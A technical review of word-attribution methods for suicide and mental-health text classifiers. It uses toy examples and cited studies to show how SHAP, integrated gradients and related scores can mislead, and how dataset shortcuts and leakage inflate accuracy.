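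All three give +1 to the full post and −2 to the fully masked text. They also have the same Shapley values, which split a joint effect equally between the two words. In C, for example, "not" gets 2 plus half of −7. Integrated gradients gives these scores too. The classifiers differ only when somebody edits the post:

| Words kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, suicidal, tired | +1 (0.73) | +1 (0.73) | +1 (0.73) |
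| suicidal, tired | +4 (0.98) | +2.5 (0.92) | +6 (over 0.99) |
| not, tired | −1 (0.27) | −2.5 (0.08) | +1 (0.73) |
| tired | −1 (0.27) | −1 (0.27) | −1 (0.27) |

Deleting "not" raises the log-odds to +4 in A but only to +2.5 in B. Deleting "suicidal", the word with the highest score, makes no difference in C. The sign of a score can also mislead. The word "not" scores −1.5 for the original post in A, B and C, but its effect differs between them in a post without "suicidal", such as "I'm not sleeping and I'm tired". There it has no effect in A, lowers the output in B, and raises it in C enough to get the post flagged.

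A developer who wants fewer false alarms on denials needs to know which of these classifiers they have. Strengthening the joint effect in A changes only posts that contain "suicidal", but strengthening the effect of "not" in B lowers the output for every post that contains it, including "I'm not coping".

A three-word post has eight possible outputs, one for each combination of words kept or removed. The baseline and three Shapley values are only four numbers, so classifiers that share them can still differ in four independent ways. For a 20-word post, about a million outputs are summarised in 21 numbers. Leave-one-out would distinguish A, B and C, but it gives 0 both to a word with a synonym in the post and to a word the classifier ignores.

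### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity. The result covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the output minus the baseline) and linear. Linear means, roughly, that if a model's output is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the scores for those parts. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

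Completeness alone is enough to show the difficulty when there is a single input. Suppose two classifiers use only the number of times "alone" occurs in a post, and give these log-odds:

| Occurrences of "alone" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising classifier | −2 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Peaked classifier | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a post contains "alone" twice and the baseline doesn't contain it. Any complete method must then give the count a score of +3 in both the rising and the peaked classifier. That score can't show whether a third "alone" would raise the output, because it would in the rising classifier but not in the peaked one. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the argument can be applied to each part of a sum. The model class must be rich enough to include models whose behavior near the text can vary while their scores stay the same.

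The theorems apply when someone uses the scores to decide which of two claims about the model's behaviour is true, such as "the output rises if this input rises" and "it does not". In the worst case, the share of correct decisions when the first claim is true and the share when the second is true add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. Someone who picks the first claim at random 70% of the time is right in 70% of the cases where it is true and 30% of the cases where it is false. The result also covers attempts to find out whether a model relies on an irrelevant input. A simple word-based classifier can have the same problem, for example one with the rule −1 + 2·throwaway + 4·hopeless − 4·(throwaway × hopeless). In a post that contains both words, "throwaway" has a Shapley value of 0, but in a post without "hopeless", it raises the log-odds from −1 to +1 and gets the writer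 flagged.

The scores in these theorems are calculated correctly and divide the output exactly as designed. The theorems describe the worst model in a class, and a trained suicide classifier may be far from that worst case. They exclude linear models, whose scores do show how the output responds to each input. Leave-one-out and LIME also fall outside the theorems, because their scores need not add up to the required total, but that doesn't make them reliable. The theorems assume inputs that can take many values, which fits the embeddings used by integrated gradients better than words that are either present or masked. For those words, the comparison of A, B and C is more direct evidence. The experiments in the paper used tables and images, not text.

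The theorems limit what a person can infer from SHAP's scores, but some later papers misstate them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the given explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, measured by how well its models can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones,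 and plain gradients are informative only if the model is known to be smooth enough.

Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations of single predictions. That seems too strong. They judge an explanation by whether it narrows down the whole model, and they developed this standard for tabular data. Deleting "suicidal" lowers classifier A's output from 0.73 to 0.27. This result hardly narrows down the whole model, but it is true and useful to someone examining that post.

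### Questions that direct queries can answer

Bilodeau and colleagues draw a practical lesson from their theorems: decide exactly what the explanation is for, then consider simply running the model on the relevant inputs. Once the question is definite, repeated queries can do better than elaborate attribution methods. For words, the cost depends mostly on how many combinations the question involves:

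| Question about one 200-word post | Calls beyond the original one |
|---|---|
| Does deleting this word change the decision? | 1 |
| Does the effect of this word depend on that one? | 3 |
| Does deleting any single word change the decision? | 200 |
| Does deleting any pair of words change it? | 19,900 |
| Does deleting any set of words change it? | More than 10^60 |

Developers can also query a classifier to learn how it behaves across a dataset. To estimate how often removing a denial changes the decision, a developer could randomly choose 400 posts that contain one and run the classifier on each post with and without it. This takes 800 calls and gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The developer doesn't need a theory about the model, but the edited posts must still be text that somebody might write.

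Direct queries only help once someone has thought of a question to ask. Word scores are better used before that, to pick out a few words worth testing. They will miss some, as the "throwaway" example shows, so the list should also include words that are already suspected but have low scores.

### Methods that disagree about the same text

Different attribution methods often rank the words of a text differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between explanations in their own work.

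For text, Krishna and colleagues explained a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods. Rank agreement, the share of those words that both methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is very strict. If two lists are identical except that the last word in one is moved to the top, every word changes position and the rank agreement is 0. Correlations across all the words showed less extreme disagreement, at 0.4–0.6 between LIME and other methods and 0.2–0.4 for KernelSHAP. So the methods did disagree substantially, but the paper's discussion overstates this by suggesting that they disagreed about 90% of the important words.

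Newer models still have this problem. In the dementia study, which used transformers, SHAP and integrated gradients also disagreed about many of the top tokens.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed correctly. They differ for classifier A, where "not" and "suicidal" have a joint effect, but agree exactly for classifier B, which only adds up a score for each word. Once sampling noise and differences in baseline have been ruled out, disagreement between the two methods is a sign that words are interacting, so it is better to test pairs of words than to choose the more familiar method.

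In practice, people tend to choose the familiar method. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, and the practitioners picked KernelSHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. When asked how they handled disagreements in their daily work, most described a personal rule of thumb or said they didn't know.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

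Some disagreements come from biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok measured these biases in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), using data in which no word should rank first. They built three datasets of 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. Each dataset had 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

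They then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. With no preference, the winners should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token. The researchers measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that always chose the first of 20 positions would score about 0.92, and one that chose it slightly more than half the time would score about 0.47. These are the averages over the three datasets:

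| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by input | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

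The plain gradient had the strongest preference for position, and reached 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas. ModernBERT showed less preference for position than BERT but more for particular tokens, so the newer model was not better on both measures. Integrated gradients had stronger preferences with the multiplication described earlier than without it.

Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods rather than the classifiers, but the evidence is incomplete. The output of a classifier trained on random labels may still depend more on the first token than on the tenth. A method that ranks the first token highest would then be faithful to a meaningless classifier. Methods differ greatly on the same classifier, which suggests that they contribute to the preferences, but they also measure different things. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores don't show which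 explanation is right, because both were close to 0 for every method.

A second experiment used real sentences. Each text joined three sentences, either all stating a cause or all stating none, and the dataset contained all six orders of each trio. If position made no difference, the top word should fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentences. These classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98, and the position preferences were much weaker. BERT's explanations still leaned toward the last sentence, especially in texts that stated no cause.

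The same check would work well on crisis posts. A developer can put the sentences of a three-sentence message in all six orders and see whether the highlighting moves with a sentence or stays at the end of the message. The developer will have to leave out a few posts whose sentences make sense only in their original order. If the highlighting stays at the end, rerunning the classifier on each version with its last sentence removed shows whether the classifier itself gives extra weight to whichever sentence comes last, or only the explanation does.

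### Words that share credit

Certain words tend to appear together in distress posts. Suppose nearly every training post that contains "hopeless" also contains "alone", and vice versa. Training then does little to determine how much each word counts. One classifier might add 4 for "hopeless" and nothing for "alone", another might do the reverse, and a third might add 2 for each. All three produce the same output for posts with both words or neither, so their accuracy is almost the same.

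For a post with both words, the three classifiers give "hopeless" and "alone" scores of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. Each pair of scores accurately describes its own classifier. But a team that happened to train the one that ignores "alone" could publish a word list without it, and readers might conclude, without support from the data, that loneliness has little to do with suicidal language. The choice of classifier matters for the rare post that contains "alone" but not "hopeless", because only two of the three respond to "alone".

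The way a program fills in masked words can also shift credit from one word to another. Suppose the classifier uses only "hopeless", and that "hopeless" and "alone" always occur together, in half of all posts. If the program replaces masked words with ones that fit the remaining text, masking "hopeless" while keeping "alone" brings "hopeless" back. Compared with a post containing neither word, the classifier's output is 4 units higher for a post containing both and 2 units higher on average over all posts. The Shapley values split the 2-unit difference between that post and the average equally, giving +1 to each word, although the classifier ignores "alone". If the program uses a fixed mask instead, "alone" gets 0. Only the 0 describes how the classifier responds to "alone", since the +1 arises because posts with "alone" also contain "hopeless".

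### Retraining with another seed

Fine-tuning uses a random seed to set the classification head's initial weights and the order of the training posts. A different seed can therefore produce a classifier with the same accuracy but different top words. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the initial weights of their final layers. Across four datasets and four kinds of transformer, the top-scoring quarter of tokens from each classifier in a pair had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for SHAP. The two classifiers therefore shared roughly 72% and 79% of their top tokens, even though the comparison covered only texts that both labelled the same way.

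For integrated gradients, the overlap was barely higher than with a classifier whose final layers were random (0.50). That classifier kept its trained earlier layers, so the small difference is less serious than it looks. The difference was much larger for SHAP, with an overlap of 0.65 compared with 0.29 for the classifier with random final layers.

How much explanations vary with the training seed depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 transformers per dataset with different seeds and compared the explanations from those that were equally accurate. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the explanations were almost identical. When a random word replaced the name in the second class, each classifier's explanations for that class correlated at only about 0.7 with the average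 explanation from the other classifiers. The classifiers were still perfectly accurate, but no particular word marked that class for the explanations to highlight.

"Not suicidal" is often such a class, since a post about homework is non-suicidal mainly because of what it doesn't contain. Explanations of these posts may well change more with the random seed than explanations of explicit disclosures do. Loncour and colleagues used short artificial sentences, abstracts and news articles, so this needs checking on crisis posts. They also scored words with a different method, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

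Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders of importance, no single ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and also place one input above the other. They also trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of the models. Correlated pairs kept their order when one input was clearly more important than the other.

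Those results came from tables of data, and there is less evidence for text. On newsgroup posts, again with tree-based models, the top word was unstable in 60% of documents. In a small transformer trained on film reviews, "not" and "bad" changed order in two of five training runs. That test used attention weights, which may not behave like SHAP scores, and Caraker and colleagues call it preliminary.

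One recommendation is to average the scores over at least 25 models and report a tie wherever the order remains uncertain. Averaging suits claims about which words are useful in a dataset, but it is less suitable for explaining a single deployed classifier, because the average may give "alone" a score of 2 when that classifier gives it 0. Retraining five times is still worthwhile for a published word list, since it shows which words are there only because of the random seed.

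Switching to another kind of model can change the list even more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) contrasts linear models, in which an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs, with decision trees, in which it can. A logistic regression on single words can't represent the joint effect of "not" and "suicidal", so its explanations can't show that effect, however accurate the model is.

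### Scores for pairs of words

The most direct remedy for missing combinations is to score them. For two words i and j, the interaction score is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

interaction = f(full text) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both)

For "not" and "suicidal", the pair score in classifier A is 1 − 4 + 1 − 1 = −3. It is 0 in B and −7 in C, so it distinguishes the three classifiers, which single-word scores could not do. The formula measures the interaction between the two words while the rest of the post is unchanged. Shapley interaction scores average that interaction over versions of the post with other words masked as well. The averaging makes no difference here because "tired" has a separate effect.

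A 200-word post has 19,900 pairs of words, too many to display and usually too many to compute. Restricting the search to the ten highest-scoring words leaves 45 pairs and takes 56 calls, including the one for the full text. It also makes sense to include every negation, whatever its score. Some effects involve three or more words, as "not", "want" and "die" might in "I do not want to die", and pair scores can only partly describe them.

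Scoring pairs of phrases instead of pairs of tokens reduces the number of pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of explanation. Its examples come from fact-checking, where a name that appears in both the claim and the evidence matters because the two mentions match. In a hospital note, the useful pair might be "patient denies" and "thoughts of ending her life".

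An interaction score has an ambiguity of its own. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative score doesn't reveal whether two inputs can replace each other or one switches the other off. The earlier examples include both cases:

| Pair | Neither | First word only | Second word only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, suicidal | −2 | −2 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
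| hopeless, despairing | −2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −5 |

"Not" partly cancels "suicidal", while "hopeless" and "despairing" are each enough alone. A developer would respond to these two findings in opposite ways, so the four outputs are worth reporting with the interaction score. Reporting them requires no extra calls to the classifier.

### Agreement and narrower claims

Another common safeguard is to compare several methods. Kamp and colleagues offer some support for this. In all six of their combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference. This overlap is partly arithmetic, because if five methods are close to an even spread across positions, the method furthest from them will usually also be furthest from an even spread.

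Most methods can also agree on a score that doesn't answer the question being asked. For "not" in classifier A, the leave-one-out score is furthest from the others, but it is the only one that predicts what happens when somebody deletes the word. Voting among methods, as Ben Dayan and colleagues did, would favour LIME and Shapley values because their scores are closer together. Methods that share a baseline can also share its faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree, which would make agreement weaker evidence of faithfulness. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, changing the scores a great deal while barely changing the predictions.

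Scoring larger units of text often makes explanations more stable. In *More Than Words (2021)*, sentence scores mostly changed less between training runs than token scores did, although token scores were more stable on some datasets. A post has fewer sentences than words, so some of the agreement between runs comes from having fewer items to rank.

The remaining option is to claim less. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should publish them with its scores. For a suicide classifier, that means reporting at least the target, the baseline, the way of removing words and the number of training runs. Günther and colleagues suggest checking that an explanation also holds for inputs close to the original. For text, a developer could write ten paraphrases of a post and report only the words whose scores keep the same sign in all of them.

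The wording of a claim should also match the evidence. A score of −1.5 for "not" is far from enough to show that the classifier understands denial. A narrower claim is that deleting "not" from this post raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.98. This is true of classifier A but false of B, and checking it takes one extra call.

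## Checking whether the model learned the condition or the dataset

A word explanation can describe a classifier correctly and still mislead a reader about the condition. Take a made-up depression classifier that computes log-odds = −2 + 3·depression + 0.5·bed, and three invented posts:

| Post | Log-odds | Probability of "depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| "My depression is back and I can't get out of bed" | +1.5 | 0.82 |
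| "I can't get out of bed and nothing feels good" | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| "My sister studies depression in mice" | +1 | 0.73 |

In the first post, "depression" gets a score of +3, and deleting it lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.18. The explanation is faithful, and a clinician would find it sensible. But the classifier has mostly learned that people who post in a depression forum use the word "depression". It misses the second writer, who describes symptoms without naming an illness and may be the person a screening tool most needs to find.

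A shortcut like "throwaway" is easy to spot in a list of the classifier's top words. "Depression" is harder to judge, because it would be a plausible top word whether the classifier recognised the illness or only the label that writers give themselves. To find out which, a developer has to look at how the dataset was built and test the classifier on whole groups of posts.

### Shortcuts from the way texts are collected

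Control posts on unrelated topics make the task too easy. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) describes a dataset whose positive posts came from forums such as r/depression and r/ADHD. Hasan and Saquer searched for posts in which users disclosed their own condition, so the search favored text containing self-given labels. The control posts came from forums on politics, sports, bicycle touring and confidence. The mental-health posts averaged about 36 pronouns each and the controls about 12. Only 3% of the mental-health posts contained a link, compared with 26% of the controls.

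The best F1 on this dataset was 0.995, and it was still 0.960 on posts from forums left out of training. Hasan and Saquer offer these scores as evidence of the dataset's quality. The second score makes it unlikely that the models had just memorised particular forums, but the new control posts were about travel and geopolitics, so a model could still do well by separating personal stories from public topics. Personal posts about grief, divorce or exam stress by people who are not depressed would be better controls. The suicidal-ideation dataset in the same collection comes closer to this, with controls from forums such as r/bipolar and r/socialanxiety, and its best F1 was lower, at 0.931.

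When posts are collected by keyword search, a classifier can learn the search terms instead of the condition. *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes* uses 800 Reddit posts sorted by the main cause of the writer's distress, such as drugs and alcohol. The team found candidate posts with the help of keywords, read each one in full and dropped those with several competing causes. Reading removes unsuitable posts but can't recover those the search missed. If a search uses "drinking", that may well be the top word for the class simply because the search selected posts containing it. A post that says only "I finish a bottle most nights" would be missing from the test set too, so the accuracy figure won't reveal the problem.

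Hospital notes have no forum labels, but Garg and colleagues show that the ScAN dataset has construction rules of its own. It draws on hospital stays with a diagnosis code related to suicide or overdose. By one estimate they cite, such codes capture only about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of attempts, so a classifier trained on ScAN learns from cases the hospital had already recognised. The classifier published with the dataset also combines "unsure" passages about attempts with "negative" ones. Since 17.1% of the unsure passages contain words expressing uncertainty, combining the two labels could teach a model to treat a clinician's doubt as evidence that there was no attempt.

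References to the past create a subtler shortcut. In the published figures, about 74% of ideation passages that mention the past are labelled "present", compared with 62% of all ideation passages, so a model could learn a small positive score for "history of". A clinician would probably accept that score because past suicidality raises a patient's risk, even though the label is supposed to record current thoughts.

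Garg and colleagues predict that models trained on these labels will flag historical mentions too often, but they didn't train a classifier to test this. They recommend reporting performance separately for each type of note section. In discharge summaries, 83.6% of the passages had no wording that signalled negation, uncertainty or the past, compared with 49.9% in the sections on the history of the present illness. A model that relied on plain mentions of suicidality would do much worse in the history sections.

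### Copied and augmented posts

A test score means little if the model has already trained on near-copies of the test posts. This problem, called leakage, can arise just from doing the preparation steps in the wrong order. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, examined a common procedure for long Reddit posts. It cuts each post into passages, duplicates passages from the rarer classes until all classes are the same size, and only then divides the data into training and test sets. Passages from one post, and even identical passages, end up on both sides. Hammad and Rababah compared this with dividing the posts first. The figures are macro-F1 scores over six classes:

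| Model | Divided last | Divided first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.960 | 0.670 |

Only XGBoost dropped from 0.96 to 0.67. According to the paper's text, all the models scored nearly perfectly before the correction, but logistic regression never did, probably because a simple model is much less able to memorise passages than a flexible one. Leakage therefore also exaggerated XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, which shrank from 0.27 to 0.01 after the correction.

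Word scores are a poor way to detect leakage. Even when a model classifies a passage by matching it to a post in its training data, the high scores can go to ordinary words such as "panic" or "voices", so the highlighting looks normal.

Boulila and colleagues found similar leakage in their Reddit data. Augmentation (swapping synonyms and deleting random words) had turned 500 schizophrenia posts into 35,000 records. When they split the records at random, a standard near-duplicate search flagged 29.1% of the test set. They then matched each altered copy to its most similar original and found that 50.2% of the test records, including every schizophrenia record, came from the same original post as a training record. This was true of 30% of the test records that the near-duplicate search didn't flag. They report that F1 for schizophrenia is close to 1 with a random split, and that it fell to 0.62–0.77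 when they kept each post and its copies on the same side of the split. They couldn't check whether the same people had written posts on both sides, because the merged data had no author names.

The corrected division may leave another shortcut in the training data. Boulila and colleagues never augmented the suicidal posts, whereas about 84% of the other training records are altered copies. A model could learn to treat missing words and odd synonyms as evidence against the "suicidal" label. The test set contains only original posts, so this would not inflate the scores, but it could make the model more likely to misclassify a cleanly written depression post as suicidal. It could also distort removal tests, because a post with deleted words resembles an augmented one. Retraining with all four classes augmented equally would show whether this happens.

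### Masking words across the whole test set

To find out how much their system relied on suspicious words, Boulila and colleagues masked them in every test post. They first masked forum vocabulary, such as "subreddit", "mods" and "throwaway", which occurs in 17.7% of the posts. They then also masked condition names and related words, including "anxiety", "depressed", "antipsychotics" and "suicidal", which occur in 45.4%. The table gives F1 scores, with a logistic regression on single words and word pairs for comparison:

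| System and test posts | All classes (macro) | Anxiety | Depression | Schizophrenia | Suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, original posts | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble, forum vocabulary masked | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| Ensemble, condition names masked too | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.965 |
| Ensemble, only posts naming no condition | 0.792 | – | – | – | – |
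| Logistic regression, original posts | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 0.945 |

A word list could not have given these answers, because "throwaway" might have a positive score in hundreds of posts even if removing it would not make the model misclassify any of them. The first control shows that the system does just as well without the listed forum words, but it covers only those words. Boulila and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style or source could still help the model. This is a real possibility because they merged five public collections, and each class drew on a different mix of them.

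The second control shows that the system relies on condition names more for some classes than for others. Masking the names lowered F1 by 0.23 for schizophrenia, 0.08 for anxiety and 0.05 for depression. A word list with each condition's name at the top of its class would suggest that the system depends on all three equally.

As in removal tests, damage to the text may cause some of the drop. The 0.792 figure avoids this problem because it comes from unaltered posts that name no condition. Boulila and colleagues consider it the appropriate estimate of performance without self-labelling. However, it does not isolate the effect of the names, because these are different posts and may contain a different mix of classes.

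The F1 for suicidal ideation barely moved after masking (0.969 to 0.965), even though "suicidal" was among the masked words. This is weak evidence about whether the system learned the condition itself, because 85% of the test posts are labelled suicidal and a program that gave every post that label would score 0.921 for the class. The share of depression posts that the system labels suicidal, before and after masking, would be more informative.

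Masking condition names also leaves other signs of an existing diagnosis. Hammad and Rababah removed disorder names from their lists of typical words to keep words about symptoms. The list for bipolar disorder still included "lithium", "lamictal" and "seroquel", drugs that people usually take after a diagnosis. The depression list included "school", "parents" and "college", which may reflect the ages of the forum's users more than their symptoms. A developer masking self-given labels should therefore also mask treatments and phrases such as "my diagnosis", then check whether the remaining words describe an illness or a group of users.

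### Testing on another dataset

Masking can only test words that somebody has thought to mask. A transfer test, in which a trained model classifies posts from another dataset, can also expose shortcuts that nobody has listed. Boulila and colleagues tried their system on depression and suicide posts collected by Haque and colleagues, after removing 83 that nearly matched posts in the main dataset. On the test half of the remaining posts, the system had a macro-F1 of 0.723 and an F1 of 0.718 for suicidal ideation.

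Only part of the fall in F1 from 0.969 to 0.718 can be evidence that the system learned the first dataset and not the condition, because the class balance also changed. The second dataset is split roughly evenly between the two classes, so suicidal posts are less common in it than in the main test set. F1 for a class drops when the class becomes less common, even if the model's error rates stay the same. In the main test set, the system labelled 19% of depression posts as suicidal and, by a calculation from the published scores, missed about 3.5% of suicidal posts. With the same error rates on an even split, its F1 for suicidal ideation would be about 0.90. Class balance does not explain the remaining fall from 0.90 to 0.72, which is still large.

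The second dataset may also be harder, since the models that Haque and colleagues trained on it did only about as well (72% accuracy). Those models date from 2021, and a newer one trained on the same posts might do better. Training one would help show how much of the fall comes from the dataset's difficulty and how much from the move to new data.

A high transfer score would not have ruled out a shortcut either. The second dataset takes its labels from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression, which also supplied posts for the first, so a model that had learned patterns specific to those forums could use them again. A stronger test would use posts from a different platform and labels from a different source, such as clinicians' ratings.

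### Planted shortcuts

Masking and transfer tests can show that a model relies on something in the dataset. To test whether attribution can find it, researchers have planted shortcuts themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) adds artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1. In one of the two harder versions, a token affects the label only if a second token is also present. In the other, the label depends on the order of the two tokens.

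The trained models classified almost every text with a planted shortcut correctly, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. The planted tokens must therefore have decided the label. A good attribution method should rank them first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top for BERT, as a range over three datasets:

| Method | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
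|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

Both rows for integrated gradients are for explanations of logits. A simple measure, the length of each token's gradient vector, worked best. It has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports, but it is a good way to find words worth testing. The ranking was different on an older recurrent network, where gradient length found only about half of the two-token shortcuts. A developer should therefore repeat the test on the model in use instead of relying on the 2021 ranking. Boulila and colleagues used the zero baseline with logits, the combination that did worst on BERT, for their word-removal experiment,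 although with fewer steps.

Real shortcuts are usually rarer and less tidy than these. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews, putting one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training set (72 reviews). GPT-2, an early language model, classified 77% of ordinary test reviews correctly. When a review contained the name associated with the opposite label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. In a test with even rarer shortcuts, a name that went with its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A hospital's standard phrase or one frequent poster's signature could affect a suicide classifier in the same way, and a ranked list with a minimum frequency might leave it out.

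Eshuijs and colleagues swapped internal values between reviews with different names and traced the effect to a few attention heads (each one set of attention weights) in the last layers. These heads gave more attention to the planted names and pushed the output toward a label. Disabling them reduced the shortcut's effect with little harm to the rest of the classification. This method identifies a part of the model that a developer can change, which word scores alone do not.

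All of these experiments began with a known shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people can find one they don't know about. The researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background added to one class. Attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image. When an image lacked the tag, the explanations gave little sign that the model relied on it. The methods also highlighted tags in models that did not use them.

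In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a model with a planted shortcut was 4. With a gradient-based explanation it was 3, whether or not the researchers had mentioned possible shortcuts beforehand. Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and saw a concept-based explanation clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

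*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanations differently and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion, that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026), however, gives a reason to distrust even the successes. In a famous case, an explanation of a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers then found that the watermark occurred mainly in one class. The paper argues that these two findings don't prove that attribution reveals what a model has learned, because methods may highlight a feature for being conspicuous. In a post, "suicidal" would be conspicuous in this sense, so its high score alone doesn't show that it helped the model tell the classes apart.

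*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for shortcuts more systematically in classifiers that use both images and text. For each input, it measures how much the classifier relies on the image and how much on the text, then compares this with the usual pattern for clean inputs. It flagged 73.8% of the cases with a planted text shortcut and none of the clean ones. The method needs clean cases for comparison, though. If nearly every depression post in a dataset names depression, relying on that word is the usual pattern, so the method would not flag it.

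*UNMASK* (2026) instead requires candidate shortcuts to be exact rules about words, counts or lengths, which a program can check on every text. Rules such as "contains a link" or "has more than 30 pronouns" could describe the differences in the Reddit benchmark, whereas scores for single words would spread them over dozens of entries.

### Concepts instead of words

A risk factor such as financial trouble also involves many words, so some researchers look for it inside the model. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for ALBERT, a small transformer, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each of the transformer's internal vectors as a sum of a few simpler parts:

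x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

Here x is the 768-number vector for one token, and b is a fixed starting vector. Each d_i is one of 4,096 directions that the autoencoder learns, and f_i is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises large values of f_i, so most are zero for any given token. Researchers can then read the posts that activate a direction most and assign it a topic, such as immigration or family problems.

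Ghanadian and colleagues compared two versions of ALBERT. One had trained on the Maryland suicide-risk posts, and the other on a mixture of those posts and machine-written ones covering more topics. For each topic, they averaged the activations over posts about it and over general Reddit posts, then measured how far apart the two averages pointed:

separability = 1 − cosine similarity(topic average, general average)

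| Topic | Maryland posts only | With machine-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

Separability rose for 11 of the 13 topics, and the paper concludes that the extra posts gave the model clearer representations of risk factors. But the topic posts in the test were machine-written and the general posts were real, so some of the separation may reflect writing style. Style can't explain why unemployment scored so much higher than immigration, since both sets of posts were machine-written. It could explain much of the overall rise, though, because only the second model had trained on machine-written posts. Comparing each topic with machine-written posts on neutral subjects would remove this difference.

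Even a clean measurement of separability would not show that the model uses a topic to classify posts. Suppose a model represents each post with two numbers, which average (1, 0) for general posts and (1, 1) for posts about immigration. The separability is 0.29. If the classification head computes the log-odds as 2 × the first number − 1, both groups get +1 on average, and setting the second number to zero doesn't change the output, even though that number distinguishes the two groups.

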